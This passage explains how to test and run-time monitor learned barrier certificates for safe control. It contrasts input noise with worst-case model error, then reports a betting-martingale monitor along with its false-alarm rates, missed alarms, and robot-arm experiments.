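With noise w on the input, the system becomes ẋ = f(x) + g(x)(u + w), so the disturbance g(x)w can push the state only in directions that the input can. In the standard Dubins model of a car, the car moves forward at constant speed and the input sets how fast it turns. Noise on this input changes the heading but cannot push the car sideways the way a crosswind would. The controller could therefore pass the test with any amount of steering noise and still fail in wind.

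Random noise also partly cancels over time. For example, suppose the system ẋ = u is subject to independent noise between −0.2 and 0.2, drawn 100 times a second. After one second, the noise has moved the state by about 0.012 (one standard deviation), while a constant model error of 0.2 moves it by 0.2, 17 times as far. The robust condition must hold for the constant error and for errors that always point toward the boundary, both of which random noise is very unlikely to produce.

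A stronger test would search for the worst residual within the error bound at each state and apply it in simulation. Passing this test would still show only that the certificate holds for errors within the bound, not that the bound contains the real error. The V-OCBF paper does not claim such a guarantee and says that its training does not explicitly cover adversarial disturbances or worst-case model errors.

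### Monitoring a certificate while the system runs

A controller can also keep testing its assumptions during operation. A single measured residual larger than ε plus the noise limit refutes a deterministic error bound. In a random system, one step toward the boundary is only weak evidence against a certificate, because a valid certificate may allow such steps occasionally.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical test for this case in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. Their barrier function b uses the opposite sign convention from h. It is non-negative everywhere and at least 1 outside the safe set, and its expected value must not increase from one step to the next while the system is in the safe set. If this condition holds, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the initial value b(x₀).

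The monitor works like a gambler who bets that b will rise. It starts with M₀ = 1 and updates

M_{t+1} = M_t [1 + λ_t (b(x_{t+1}) − b(x_t))],

where the size of the bet, λ_t, depends only on past observations and lies between 0 and 1/b(x_t), so M can never become negative. If the certificate condition holds, no bet has a positive expected gain, and M does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20, and at most 5% of runs with a valid certificate cause a false alarm. This limit does not depend on how long the run lasts or when the engineer decides to stop it, and the test needs no model of the dynamics, no Lipschitz constant and no norm bound.

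The monitor bets more when b has recently risen steadily and stops betting when b has been falling. It gives less weight to older changes, because an earlier fall in b could otherwise hide a recent rise. The engineer can also vary the alarm threshold during the run. A lower threshold at the start detects problems sooner but raises the limit on false alarms, which reached 13.6% in the experiments with α = 5%.

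Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 starting states per system, with 1,000 runs from each. With a constant threshold and valid certificates, the highest false alarm rate for any starting state was 0.9% in one system and zero in the other. They then disturbed the second system, an oscillator, from step 100 onward, which invalidated its certificate. The alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of the starting states. It also exceeded 5% for 79% of the starting states in a third system, whose neural barrier was invalid from the beginning.

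The monitor raised no alarm in many runs where the certificate was invalid. When the threshold started high, it raised an alarm in 47% of the runs for each of these two systems. The false-alarm guarantee does not cover missed alarms, so the absence of an alarm does not confirm the certificate. An alarm also does not mean that the system is about to become unsafe. The disturbed oscillator never left its safe set, even though its certificate was no longer valid.

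In the third system, stopping at an alarm reduced the share of runs that left the safe set from 42.9% to 22.7%. The researchers also simulated a robot arm controlled by a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated motion commands or a constant force on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs without the monitor, and in 19 when an alarm locked the arm. Retraining on the collected runs reduced the failure rate further, to 0.04% in the third system and 0.56% for the arm, but it required data from runs in which the certificate or the controller had already failed.

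An alarm can come too late because the growth of M is limited. Since λ_t is at most 1/b(x_t), a rise in b can multiply M by no more than it multiplies b. If b rises steadily from 0.1 to 1, M reaches at most 10, and the system arrives at the edge of the safe set without an alarm at the threshold of 20. Even under a valid certificate with b(x₀) = 0.1, up to 10% of runs can leave the safe set, so one such run is not strong enough evidence against the certificate. In some of the robot runs, the arm left the workspace after only 35 to 39 steps, before M was large enough to raise an alarm.
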